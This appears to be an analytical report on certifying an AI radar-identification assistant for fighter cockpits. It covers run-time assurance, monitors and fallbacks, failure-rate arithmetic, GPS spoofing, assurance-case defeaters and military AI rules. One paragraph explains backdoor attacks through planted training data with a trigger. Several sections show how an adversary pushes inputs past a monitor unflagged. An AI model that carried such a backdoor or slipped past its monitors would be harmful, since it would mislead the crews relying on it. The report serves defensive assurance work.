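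The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, but it must be able to bring the aircraft to a safe state from every point where the complex function operates. Developers also need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour at each of those points. Where either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation.

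ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but expects that parts of it may suit crewed ones. The standard allows a human to serve as the recovery function, so a pilot who takes over from the radar assistant could in principle fit the architecture, provided the pilot can perform that function.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has been in service on the F-16 since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*.

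In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 *g*. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover before Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

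The designers also asked pilots how late a recovery should start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and recovered when they reached the limit of their comfort. Under the resulting criterion, a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft loses more than 1,300 feet in that time.

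One pilot in a later study thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. An unwanted message from an adviser is less intrusive than an aircraft taking the controls, but the remark suggests that even the earlier target of one false alarm per sortie may allow too many.

### The X-62A safeguards

Auto GCAS takes over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, continuously calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180° turn immediately. The smallest safety margin along that predicted path is *h*. The software then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

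command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = e^(−*β* max(0, *h*))

The constant *β* determines how early the software intervenes. *λ* rises from close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit. As an illustration, if *λ* is 0.9 and the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 20° per second while the backup commands a roll away at 10° per second, the aircraft rolls away at 7° per second.

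Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a forbidden area. It limited commands to between 0.2 and 4 *g*, although the measured load briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a *g*. The aircraft also bobbed slightly when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit. The mathematical guarantee holds only for a simplified aircraft model that does not include wind.

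The pilots were trying to break the limits, so these tests had an opponent, unlike most of the monitor tests described earlier. But the pilots controlled only the stick and could not falsify the aircraft's position or height. A human flew throughout, so the tests also don't show how the safeguards work with an AI agent in control.

Keeping a safe distance from other aircraft is harder, and Singletary and colleagues leave it to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had combined it with staying out of a forbidden area in simulation, using a model of the X-62A under a neural-network controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a planned two-aircraft flight test of such a controller. It requires safety only for "reasonable" speeds, turns and altitudes of the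 lead aircraft, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Unlike a friendly leader, an enemy will not agree to fly within such limits or transmit his true position, and replayed radar pulses can make his aircraft appear in the wrong place.

### No trusted backup for a radar's identity

Nagarajan and colleagues think run-time assurance could also be applied to sensor fusion, which is closer to the assistant's work, but a trusted backup is hard to find. When the danger is hitting the ground, height has an agreed meaning, several instruments can measure it, and pulling up leads away from the ground. It is harder to establish whether a radar signal comes from a missile battery, because the source is far away and the enemy is trying to hide what it is. A backup that uses the same pulses has the same error floor as the assistant, and a backup that could always identify the source would make the assistant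 unnecessary.

*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a presentation by a U.S. Air Force test commander, includes a flowchart that covers complex systems with unpredictable outputs. If those outputs cannot be "bounded with physical certainty", the test or the system needs a redesign. Engineers can limit the turn that a cockpit assistant recommends, but no physical limit can ensure that a label such as "Radar B" is correct.

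The closest thing to a backup is a fixed rule, such as keeping 50 kilometres away from any radar whose beam stays on the aircraft. It needs no learned model, and engineers could test it thoroughly. But if two such radars are 80 kilometres apart, the rule forbids flying between them, and with a few more transmitters the enemy could leave the aircraft no permitted route. The rule also doesn't protect against an air-defence battery beside the detour that isn't transmitting.

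Under the coverage requirement in F3269, developers would have to prohibit using the assistant wherever good decoys might be present. That would exclude much of the territory an air force would buy it for. Developers could instead require the backup only to ensure that the pilot knows an unidentified radar is there.

### Four responses for the assistant

After an alarm, an adviser can stop giving advice, mark its advice as doubtful, show only the sensor data, or restrict itself to functions still inside the domain. The table applies these responses to two signals that the monitor has flagged. The first comes from the unrecorded 5.6 GHz radar that the classifier mistook for a ship's radar and that is now holding its beam on the aircraft. The second is a genuine Radar B signal only 8 decibels above the noise, when the domain requires 10. The examples and their numbers are illustrative.

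| Response | Unrecorded radar | Weak Radar B signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mark the advice as doubtful | "Ship's radar, doubtful" | "Radar B, doubtful", with a suggested turn |
| Show only the sensor data | Bearing, 5.6 GHz, 250 µs, steady beam | Bearing, 9.4 GHz, 450 µs, steady beam |
| Restrict itself to functions in domain | "Unknown radar", with its bearing; other radars named as usual | "Unknown radar", with its bearing; other radars named as usual |

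Silence is the worst of these responses, because the assistant is also silent when it detects no radar, and the pilot cannot tell the two cases apart. Suppose 10 of 100 stretches of a route contain an active missile radar, and the monitor rejects the signal in three of them. The assistant is silent on 93 stretches, of which three, or 3.2%, are dangerous. That is above the earlier threshold of about 2%, so the pilot should detour whether or not the assistant gives a warning, which makes the assistant useless. The assistant could solve this problem by announcing that it has detected a radar it cannot identify, but that would not reveal batteries whose radars are off.

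Marking the advice as doubtful is useful for the weak signal, because the model's answer is probably still right. It is dangerous for the unrecorded radar, because the model has no basis for the name it gives, and the pilot may remember "ship" but forget "doubtful".

The sensor data are more useful than that wrong name. In the simplest design, the pulse interval limits the radar's range to 37.5 kilometres, and the steady beam suggests tracking. Few pilots could work this out in six seconds, but a conventional program could, and it could display "short-range radar, probably tracking".

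Restricting the assistant leaves the pilot with the most help, because it can still name the other radars. But if it also recommends a detour around every unknown radar, the enemy can turn the aircraft with any strange signal and no longer needs a convincing decoy. The best design would probably report the unknown radar with its bearing and beam behaviour, let the pilot decide whether to detour, and show a doubtful name only for faults that developers have tested, such as a slightly weak signal.

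### Pilots and unreliable advice

McGuirl and Sarter tested how pilots respond to a close civil equivalent of such displays in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that diagnosed icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis could make things worse. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence. Those who saw it had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't help.

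This supports showing pilots how uncertain the aid is, but two conditions of the icing study would be missing in a fighter. First, a pilot in icing soon feels whether the response is working, while a pilot who ignores a radar warning may learn nothing until a missile is on its way. Second, nobody manipulates the aid's confidence in icing. A good decoy would get a high confidence score, and the display would then encourage the pilot to trust a false identification.

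*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) provides the best-known figure for the effect of unreliable advice. It combined results from some 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. People did worse with an aid than without one once its reliability fell below about 70%, and reliability mattered more when they were busy. Fighter pilots are often busy, but the 70% figure doesn't transfer directly to them because it treats an aid's reliability as fixed, and the enemy can change it by switching on decoys. The figure also takes little account of how much worse it is to ignore a real threat than to turn for a false one. In the earlier example, a turn is justified even when a warning is right only 3% of the time, but a pilot who has seen that many false warnings will probably stop obeying them.

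A newer trial comes closer to a military cockpit. FlightGlobal reports that 24 students of the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet with and without a tablet-based AI assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures. Stanford University researchers wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures, but were still analysing the results when the report was published. If every student flew both ways, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The failures came from a test plan, so even a large benefit would not show how pilots cope when an enemy causes the ambiguity.

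### EASA's objectives for errors and failures

If a voice interface degrades, EASA's concept paper calls muting it "neither sufficient nor acceptable" and requires the system to offer another way to communicate. The rule covers only spoken interfaces, but the reasoning applies equally to a radar display.

When a failure occurs, EASA wants the system to diagnose it, propose a solution, help the user carry it out and tell the user that it keeps a log. These objectives fit a broken antenna well. The assistant could report that it no longer receives signals from the left, suggest a heading that lets another antenna cover that side, and record the fault for the mechanics.

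They fit the unrecorded radar less well, because nothing has failed. The assistant can report that the signal matches no known emitter, but it cannot determine whether the cause is a new weapon, a wartime mode or a transmitter on a truck. EASA also wants users to know when normal service will resume, but here that depends on the enemy. The log is more useful here than in civil flying, because recording the strange signal is the first step towards adding it to the library.

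Under EASA's objectives for error management, the system should tolerate the user's mistakes, give the user a chance to detect them and report those it finds. The examples are mostly wrong or missing entries that a computer can compare with an expected value, such as a radio frequency the pilot forgot to change. EASA also warns that users may rely too heavily on AI and stop checking other information. A pilot who follows advice based on a decoy makes an error of that sort, but the assistant has no correct value to compare it with. If the decoy copies Radar B well enough, no alarm sounds and the fallback never starts.

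## What a certificate still claims when the enemy contests the boundary

When no alarm sounds, the crew has only the assurances given at certification. A certificate is an authority's signed finding that a product meets its requirements under stated conditions. An enemy can change how often those conditions hold, but not the finding itself.

### Three ways to fail

A learned function can fail in three situations. The input may be inside the domain and the model errs anyway. It may be outside, and the monitor detects this but the fallback fails. Or it may be outside without the monitor noticing, and the crew acts on a wrong answer. If *u* is the share of cases outside the domain, *s* is the monitor's detection rate, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the failure rates in these situations, the total is

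(1 − *u*)*f*₁ + *us* *f*₂ + *u*(1 − *s*)*f*₃

Suppose the rates are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5. In peacetime, 0.1% of cases are outside the domain, and the monitor detects 90% of them. In war, the enemy uses signals that push 30% of cases outside, and the monitor detects only 40% of those. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Failure rate | Contribution in peacetime | Contribution in war |
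|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.0007 |
| Outside, detected | 0.05 | 0.000045 | 0.006 |
| Outside, missed | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| Total | | about 0.0011 | about 0.097 |

The wartime total is about 88 times higher, although the model is the same and still meets its specification inside the domain. Improving the model would hardly help, because even one that never erred inside its domain would remove less than 1% of wartime failures, compared with 91% in peacetime. A monitor that detected everything would help much more, but the total would still be about 0.016, or 14 times the peacetime figure, because the fallback would handle nearly a third of the cases.

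The total is a weighted average, and the enemy influences the weights. If the three failure rates stay fixed, the total is guaranteed only to be no higher than the largest of them, which is 0.5 here. Developers who want to promise a total below 1% against any enemy therefore need all three rates below 1%. That requires a very good fallback and missed inputs that do almost no harm. Limiting what the assistant may recommend is one way to reduce that harm.

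The enemy can also change the failure rates. An alarm that leaves the pilot six seconds to decide raises the fallback's failure rate. Counterfeit signals are more damaging because they count as inside the domain. Suppose every signal is within the written limits, but a tenth come from perfect decoys, all of which the assistant misnames. If it fails on 0.001 of the other signals, the failure rate inside the domain is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101. That slightly exceeds the wartime total in the table, even though nothing has left the domain. The comparison treats all failures as equal, although a misnamed decoy usually does less harm than a misnamed battery.

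The formula also leaves out false alarms, which replace good answers with the fallback's. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of inputs inside the domain, and the fallback fails in 5% of those cases, the peacetime failure rate roughly triples, from 0.0011 to about 0.0035, even though the same monitor protects the crew in war.

### What failure-free trials can support

Developers have to get the failure rates from tests. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. It extends the earlier calculation, in which 300 error-free tests supported an error rate below 1%, to any failure rate *p*:

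(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three thousand failure-free trials thus support a rate below 0.1%, provided that the trials resemble operations.

Inputs in combat may not resemble the test inputs for long. With the peacetime mix above, about three of the 3,000 trials would involve an input outside the domain, far too few to estimate how the system handles such inputs. If the test team adds 300 trials with decoys and all of them succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, but only for decoys like the ones the team built. The team can't run trials of a war reserve mode that nobody has recorded, so it can't calculate a limit for that mode.

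When an enemy adapts, the count of trials also has to start again. If an air force flies 100 sorties a day and counts each as one independent trial, it has 300 trials after three days. Even with no failures, 300 trials can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Haun found over Kosovo that tactics seldom worked for more than a few days, so the evidence may be out of date before it is strong enough to use.

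Civil regulators require failures that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so regulators rely on analysis, redundancy and a disciplined development process. Learning assurance extends that approach to trained models. But the analysis requires a description of what can go wrong, and an opponent's actions are much harder to describe than random faults.

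Some attacks stay hidden however many trials testers run. In a backdoor attack, an enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a chosen trigger, such as a particular pattern of pulses. The National Academies consider testing for every trigger intractable. They suggest that testers plant their own backdoor and check whether the run-time monitor catches the resulting failure. This test is useful, but it shows only that the monitor detects the testers' backdoor.

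### Which claims survive

Whether a claim about the assistant holds up depends on what its truth rests on. The four claims below are all illustrative.

| Claim | What the enemy can do to it |
|---|---|
| When a Radar B transmits in a recorded mode, the assistant names it correctly 99.9% of the time | Make it apply less often, by using other modes |
| The assistant cannot move the controls | Nothing through the sensors |
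| Turning away is the right advice while the enemy has no more than 40 false transmitters for 10 batteries | Buy more transmitters |
| Fewer than one piece of advice in a thousand is wrong | Make it false overnight, by changing the mix of signals |

The claim about Radar B stays true in war because it is conditional and covers only cases where the condition holds. The certified 99.9% is the probability that the assistant answers "Radar B" when the emitter is a Radar B. A pilot needs the reverse, the probability that the emitter is a Radar B when the assistant answers "Radar B". That probability falls as the enemy switches on decoys, while the certified figure stays the same, so a pilot who confuses the two will trust the display too much.

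The most durable guarantees are those that engineers can prove without assuming anything about the enemy. Run-time assurance provides several, such as limits on an aircraft's turns. These guarantees usually cover what the system does, not whether its decisions are correct. The enemy can also undermine them by corrupting an input. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, for example, is only as reliable as the aircraft's position data.

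A claim about a dated threat picture, such as the one about 40 transmitters, can remain true of its date yet be too old to use for planning a flight. Such claims need a date, an expiry and a person who keeps the picture current. In *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK defence*, the UK Ministry of Defence promises part of this work for AI through a rolling assessment of adversaries' AI capabilities, doctrine and likely direction.

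An overall failure rate is the easiest claim to understand, but it is the first to become invalid because it averages over conditions whose frequency the enemy can choose. A certificate can still include an overall rate if it also states the mix of conditions behind it, but the rate then holds only for that mix.

### Airliners and false satellite signals

In civil aviation, outsiders already disrupt the conditions in which approved equipment operates. Spoofers, for example, transmit false satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. Most are militaries trying to divert drones and missiles, but airliners fly through the same signals.

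Crews began reporting GPS spoofing in large numbers in September 2023, around Iraq and Iran. In one early case, a business jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, counted about 300 affected flights a day in early 2024. By that summer the count was about 1,500 a day, or about 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 flights airlines operate worldwide each day.

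A receiver's own integrity check shows how the approved figures lost their relevance. The check compares signals from more satellites than the receiver needs, so that one faulty satellite disagrees with the rest. Its designers assumed that a satellite in view would fail about once in 10,000 hours and that the check would miss one such failure in a thousand:

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per hour

This product is the "outside, missed" term of the earlier formula, leaving out the harm done. The assumed chance of a fault during a two-hour flight is 0.02%, so spoofing at 1.5% of flights is 75 times as common. The detection figure also fails, because a spoofer can imitate all the satellites consistently, and the check then finds no disagreement. The calculation is still correct for broken satellites, but it doesn't cover spoofers.

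False terrain warnings were among the worst consequences. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground ahead. With a false position, it can issue a pull-up warning while the aircraft is cruising 11 kilometres above flat land, sometimes long after it has left the spoofed area. The crew knows the warning is false at that height, but they cannot be sure on approach to an airport among mountains, and a crew that has heard several false warnings may react late to a real one. Some crews switch this look-ahead function off, which removes its real warnings along with the false ones. An older part of the system keeps working because it measures height with a radio altimeter, which the spoofer's signals don't affect.

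On some aircraft, false satellite positions also corrupted the backup, inertial navigation. It calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and needs no outside signal, but on these aircraft it regularly corrects its drift using satellite positions.

Regulators responded to interference with satellite navigation mostly through procedures and left the equipment's approvals in place. EASA and the FAA issued bulletins that describe the symptoms and advise operators to brief crews, report events and check that they can navigate by other means. EASA's bulletins of this type are recommendations, issued when it sees no need for mandatory action on the aircraft. In 2025 EASA and the airline association IATA also called for keeping a minimum network of conventional radio beacons. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, where the approaches relied on satellite navigation, for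 about a month in 2024 until the airport had an approach that did not.

That response was reasonable for airliners. They had other ways to navigate, air traffic controllers could watch them on radar, and an operator could avoid an airport. The spoofers were not trying to crash them. The slow adaptation, however, applies to fighters too. The threat was well known to engineers before 2023, yet crews still met it over Iraq with equipment whose approval gave them no information about it.

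### Defeaters, and who may declare one

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. It starts from a main claim, divides this into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as test results. A defeater is a fact that would void one of these claims. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguish three types. All three could affect the radar assistant:

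- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when a battery that the assistant called a ship's radar fires a missile.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the recordings of Radar B might turn out to be transmissions that the enemy staged for foreign listeners.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its link to the claim. If Radar B changes its mode tonight, last month's test results are still accurate but no longer support a prediction about tomorrow.

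An enemy who adapts mostly produces undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the test evidence still supports the certificate's claim. These are hard to spot from the certification file alone because each test report in it is still as sound as when it was signed.

A useful entry in the assurance case therefore names the observation that would reveal the defeater, and what happens then. For the invented assistant, some entries might look like this (all values illustrative):

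| Defeater | How it comes to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Radar B has an unrecorded mode | Unknown signals from the site of a known battery | Report "unknown radar" near known sites until the library has an entry |
| The enemy has more than 40 false transmitters | More than 50 simultaneous Radar B signals | Tell crews that the advice to turn away no longer has its tested basis |
| The enemy has a copy of the model | Intelligence, perhaps months late | Retrain or replace the model |
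| Too many cases are outside the domain | The monitor flags more than about 1.1% of signals | Withdraw the overall failure rate, keep the conditional claims |

The last threshold comes from the three-term formula. With a detection rate of 40%, a case outside the domain fails with probability 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.32. To keep the total failure probability below 1%, at most about 2.8% of cases can fall outside the domain. The monitor would flag 40% of those, or 1.1% of all signals. The calculation ignores false alarms, so it suits only a monitor whose false-alarm rate is far below 1%. It also assumes that the detection rate stays at 40%. An enemy who lowers that rate can push more cases outside the domain while the count of flagged signals stays below the threshold.

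Even a well-written list of defeaters is useless if nobody looks for them. In 2006, with no enemy involved, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years.

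In wartime somebody must also have the authority to declare that a claim no longer holds, and each candidate has a drawback. Intelligence analysts may learn of a new mode first, but they don't control the approval. The manufacturer understands the model but may not be cleared to see the recordings. The airworthiness authority can withdraw the certificate, but probably too slowly. The squadron commander can act within minutes, but he has sorties to fly and may not know what each claim depended on. In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) recommends that the American military clarify who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life and test systems against battlefield conditions absent from their training.

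One option is to let a certificate's claims expire unless somebody renews them. An American memorandum on counter-drone systems, signed in September 2026, contains a related idea. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The memorandum is meant to field equipment sooner and does not cover cockpit AI. A fixed expiry date alone would also be a weak safeguard. At the earlier illustrative rate of one new radar mode a week, the chance that none appears during a 30-day approval is about 1.4%.

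Under the same memorandum, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A change on the enemy's side therefore permits a new review only if it counts as material. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. That is fair, because a crew without the assistant faces the same radars, and an assistant whose certificate has lost its basis may still be better than none.

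The enemy can target a declaration, just as he can target a monitor. If he learns that a 51st transmitter makes an air force switch off its assistants, he will build one. The responses in the table therefore withdraw only the claim that no longer holds.

### What military rules require

Civil approval doesn't extend to a fighter. EASA's concept paper covers the fields under the European Union's basic aviation regulation, according to its foreword. Article 2 of that regulation excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities for a member state. The state only has to ensure that these flights have due regard to the regulation's safety objectives.

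European military authorities have written common rules, the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMAR), under the European Defence Agency. These largely mirror civil rules on who may design, build and maintain aircraft, and they bind a country only after it adopts them. The American counterpart for technical criteria is MIL-HDBK-516C, a Defense Department handbook from December 2014, which European authorities also used as a model for their own criteria. The handbook defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular configuration to begin, continue and end flight safely within approved usage and limits. Its criteria on electromagnetic effects mainly concern whether radio energy upsets the aircraft's equipment, which a decoy's weak, ordinary pulse would not do.

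Both sets of rules therefore leave the radar assistant's accuracy largely to other processes, unless a wrong answer could make the aircraft unsafe to fly. It is open to interpretation whether advice that leads the pilot into missile range meets that condition. "Approved usage" usually includes combat, but airworthiness engineers don't normally treat being shot down as an airworthiness failure.

Policies on military AI come closer to addressing the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence describes *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) as its principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The directive requires AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles, including reliability, and sets requirements for safety, security and assurance. The November 2024 version appears to be the current one. *AI Assurance in UK Defence*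 (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the directive. It relies on a structured reading of the text, so it identifies where problems should arise but does not measure how often they do.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, an industry handbook on how to follow the British directive recommends system cards because a description of the model alone gives too little context. A system card records the risks and environment of a whole system, so it would be a natural place to list the assistant's defeaters and their dates.

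American policy is the most explicit about an enemy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes, alongside software errors and malfunctions. A decoy that fools a correctly working sensor therefore counts as a cause of failure, though it fits poorly into civil safety and security rules. Developers must also show that they can reprogram a system quickly, and the responsible service must monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for new tests.

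"Realistic and practicable" implies a level of enemy capability without quantifying it. That is sensible for a general directive, but each programme has to decide how many decoys are practicable and whether to assume the enemy has a copy of the model. If nobody writes those assumptions down, a reviewer cannot tell whether the tests met the requirement.

Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved review. This rule is very close to a formal defeater. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, though the waiver clause doesn't mention the general duty to test.

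This provision would not cover the invented assistant. If the assistant only suggests detours, it probably isn't a weapon system and the directive doesn't apply. If the same classifier also pointed out Radar B as a target for the pilot to attack, it could become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, a category that includes functions for identifying potential targets and cueing them to an operator. The testing and monitoring duties would then apply, although a decoy would fool the assistant equally well in either role. The senior review would not apply, because the pilot still selects the target.

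The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. No new text seems to have become public by October, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide.

The memorandum's definitions match the three-term formula surprisingly well. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which corresponds to the first term. The other two terms are covered by robustness, which means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions, and controllability, which means being able to monitor and correct a system. Another clause is meant to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American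 forces depend on. It seems aimed mainly at suppliers and tampering, and no contract can stop an enemy from using a truck and a transmitter to degrade the assistant.

Rules also need people to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. By February, the office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody collects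 the observations that would reveal a defeater.

Repeated testing is also scarce. GAO found in an earlier review that Pentagon testing policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted leading practices, including iterative testing. A force that tests only once, before fielding, has no way to start a new count of trials after the enemy changes its signals.

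The Pentagon's newest programme for autonomous weapons puts more weight on combat evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October 2026 in which the programme's leaders write that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The military is to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat trials resemble operations more closely than any other trials, so they answer part of the objection to the rule of three. But they also show what the system does to the enemy, who can then change the conditions to which the results apply.

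### Whether certification should stop at safe flight

Many airworthiness engineers would keep deception out of the certificate. A certificate of safe flight protects the crew and the people below, and it should remain valid for years. A claim about enemy decoys might be secret, would go out of date in weeks, and would rest on intelligence that an airworthiness authority cannot check. If such a claim were a condition of flight, an enemy could ground a fleet by making the claim false. Operational testers and intelligence staff can better judge how a system performs against an opponent, and they already do so for radars and missiles without AI.

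The opposing view is that users don't read certificates so narrowly. A pilot who hears that the authorities have approved an assistant will assume its advice is sound where he flies. But the approval covers only conditions that the enemy is trying to remove, and a certificate that omits this misleads him even though every sentence in it is true. The airliners are some evidence for this view, since their crews trusted positions from approved receivers until the map plainly made no sense.

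The disagreement is partly about whether another document exists and reaches the crew. A narrow certificate does little harm if a dated operational test report describes what decoys can do to the assistant and is part of the squadron's briefing. But omitting deception from the certificate is dangerous if each office assumes that another has covered it. The GAO survey suggests that this could happen, because officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system are unlikely to know who updates its limits.

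The case for a narrow certificate is strongest when a function only advises and its errors don't endanger flight, and it weakens as the function gains authority. If an AI agent flies the aircraft and a false radar track can make it turn towards a friendly aircraft, deception threatens flight safety and the certificate has to address it.

A workable compromise for the assistant would be a stable certificate that refers to a dated annex. The certificate would state that the assistant cannot move the controls and that its accuracy depends on the enemy's behaviour. The annex would list the modes recorded up to a given day, the number of false transmitters assumed, and the person who can declare either the list of modes or that number out of date. It would also state, for the pilot, that the assistant cannot distinguish a missile battery from a transmitter that copies one.
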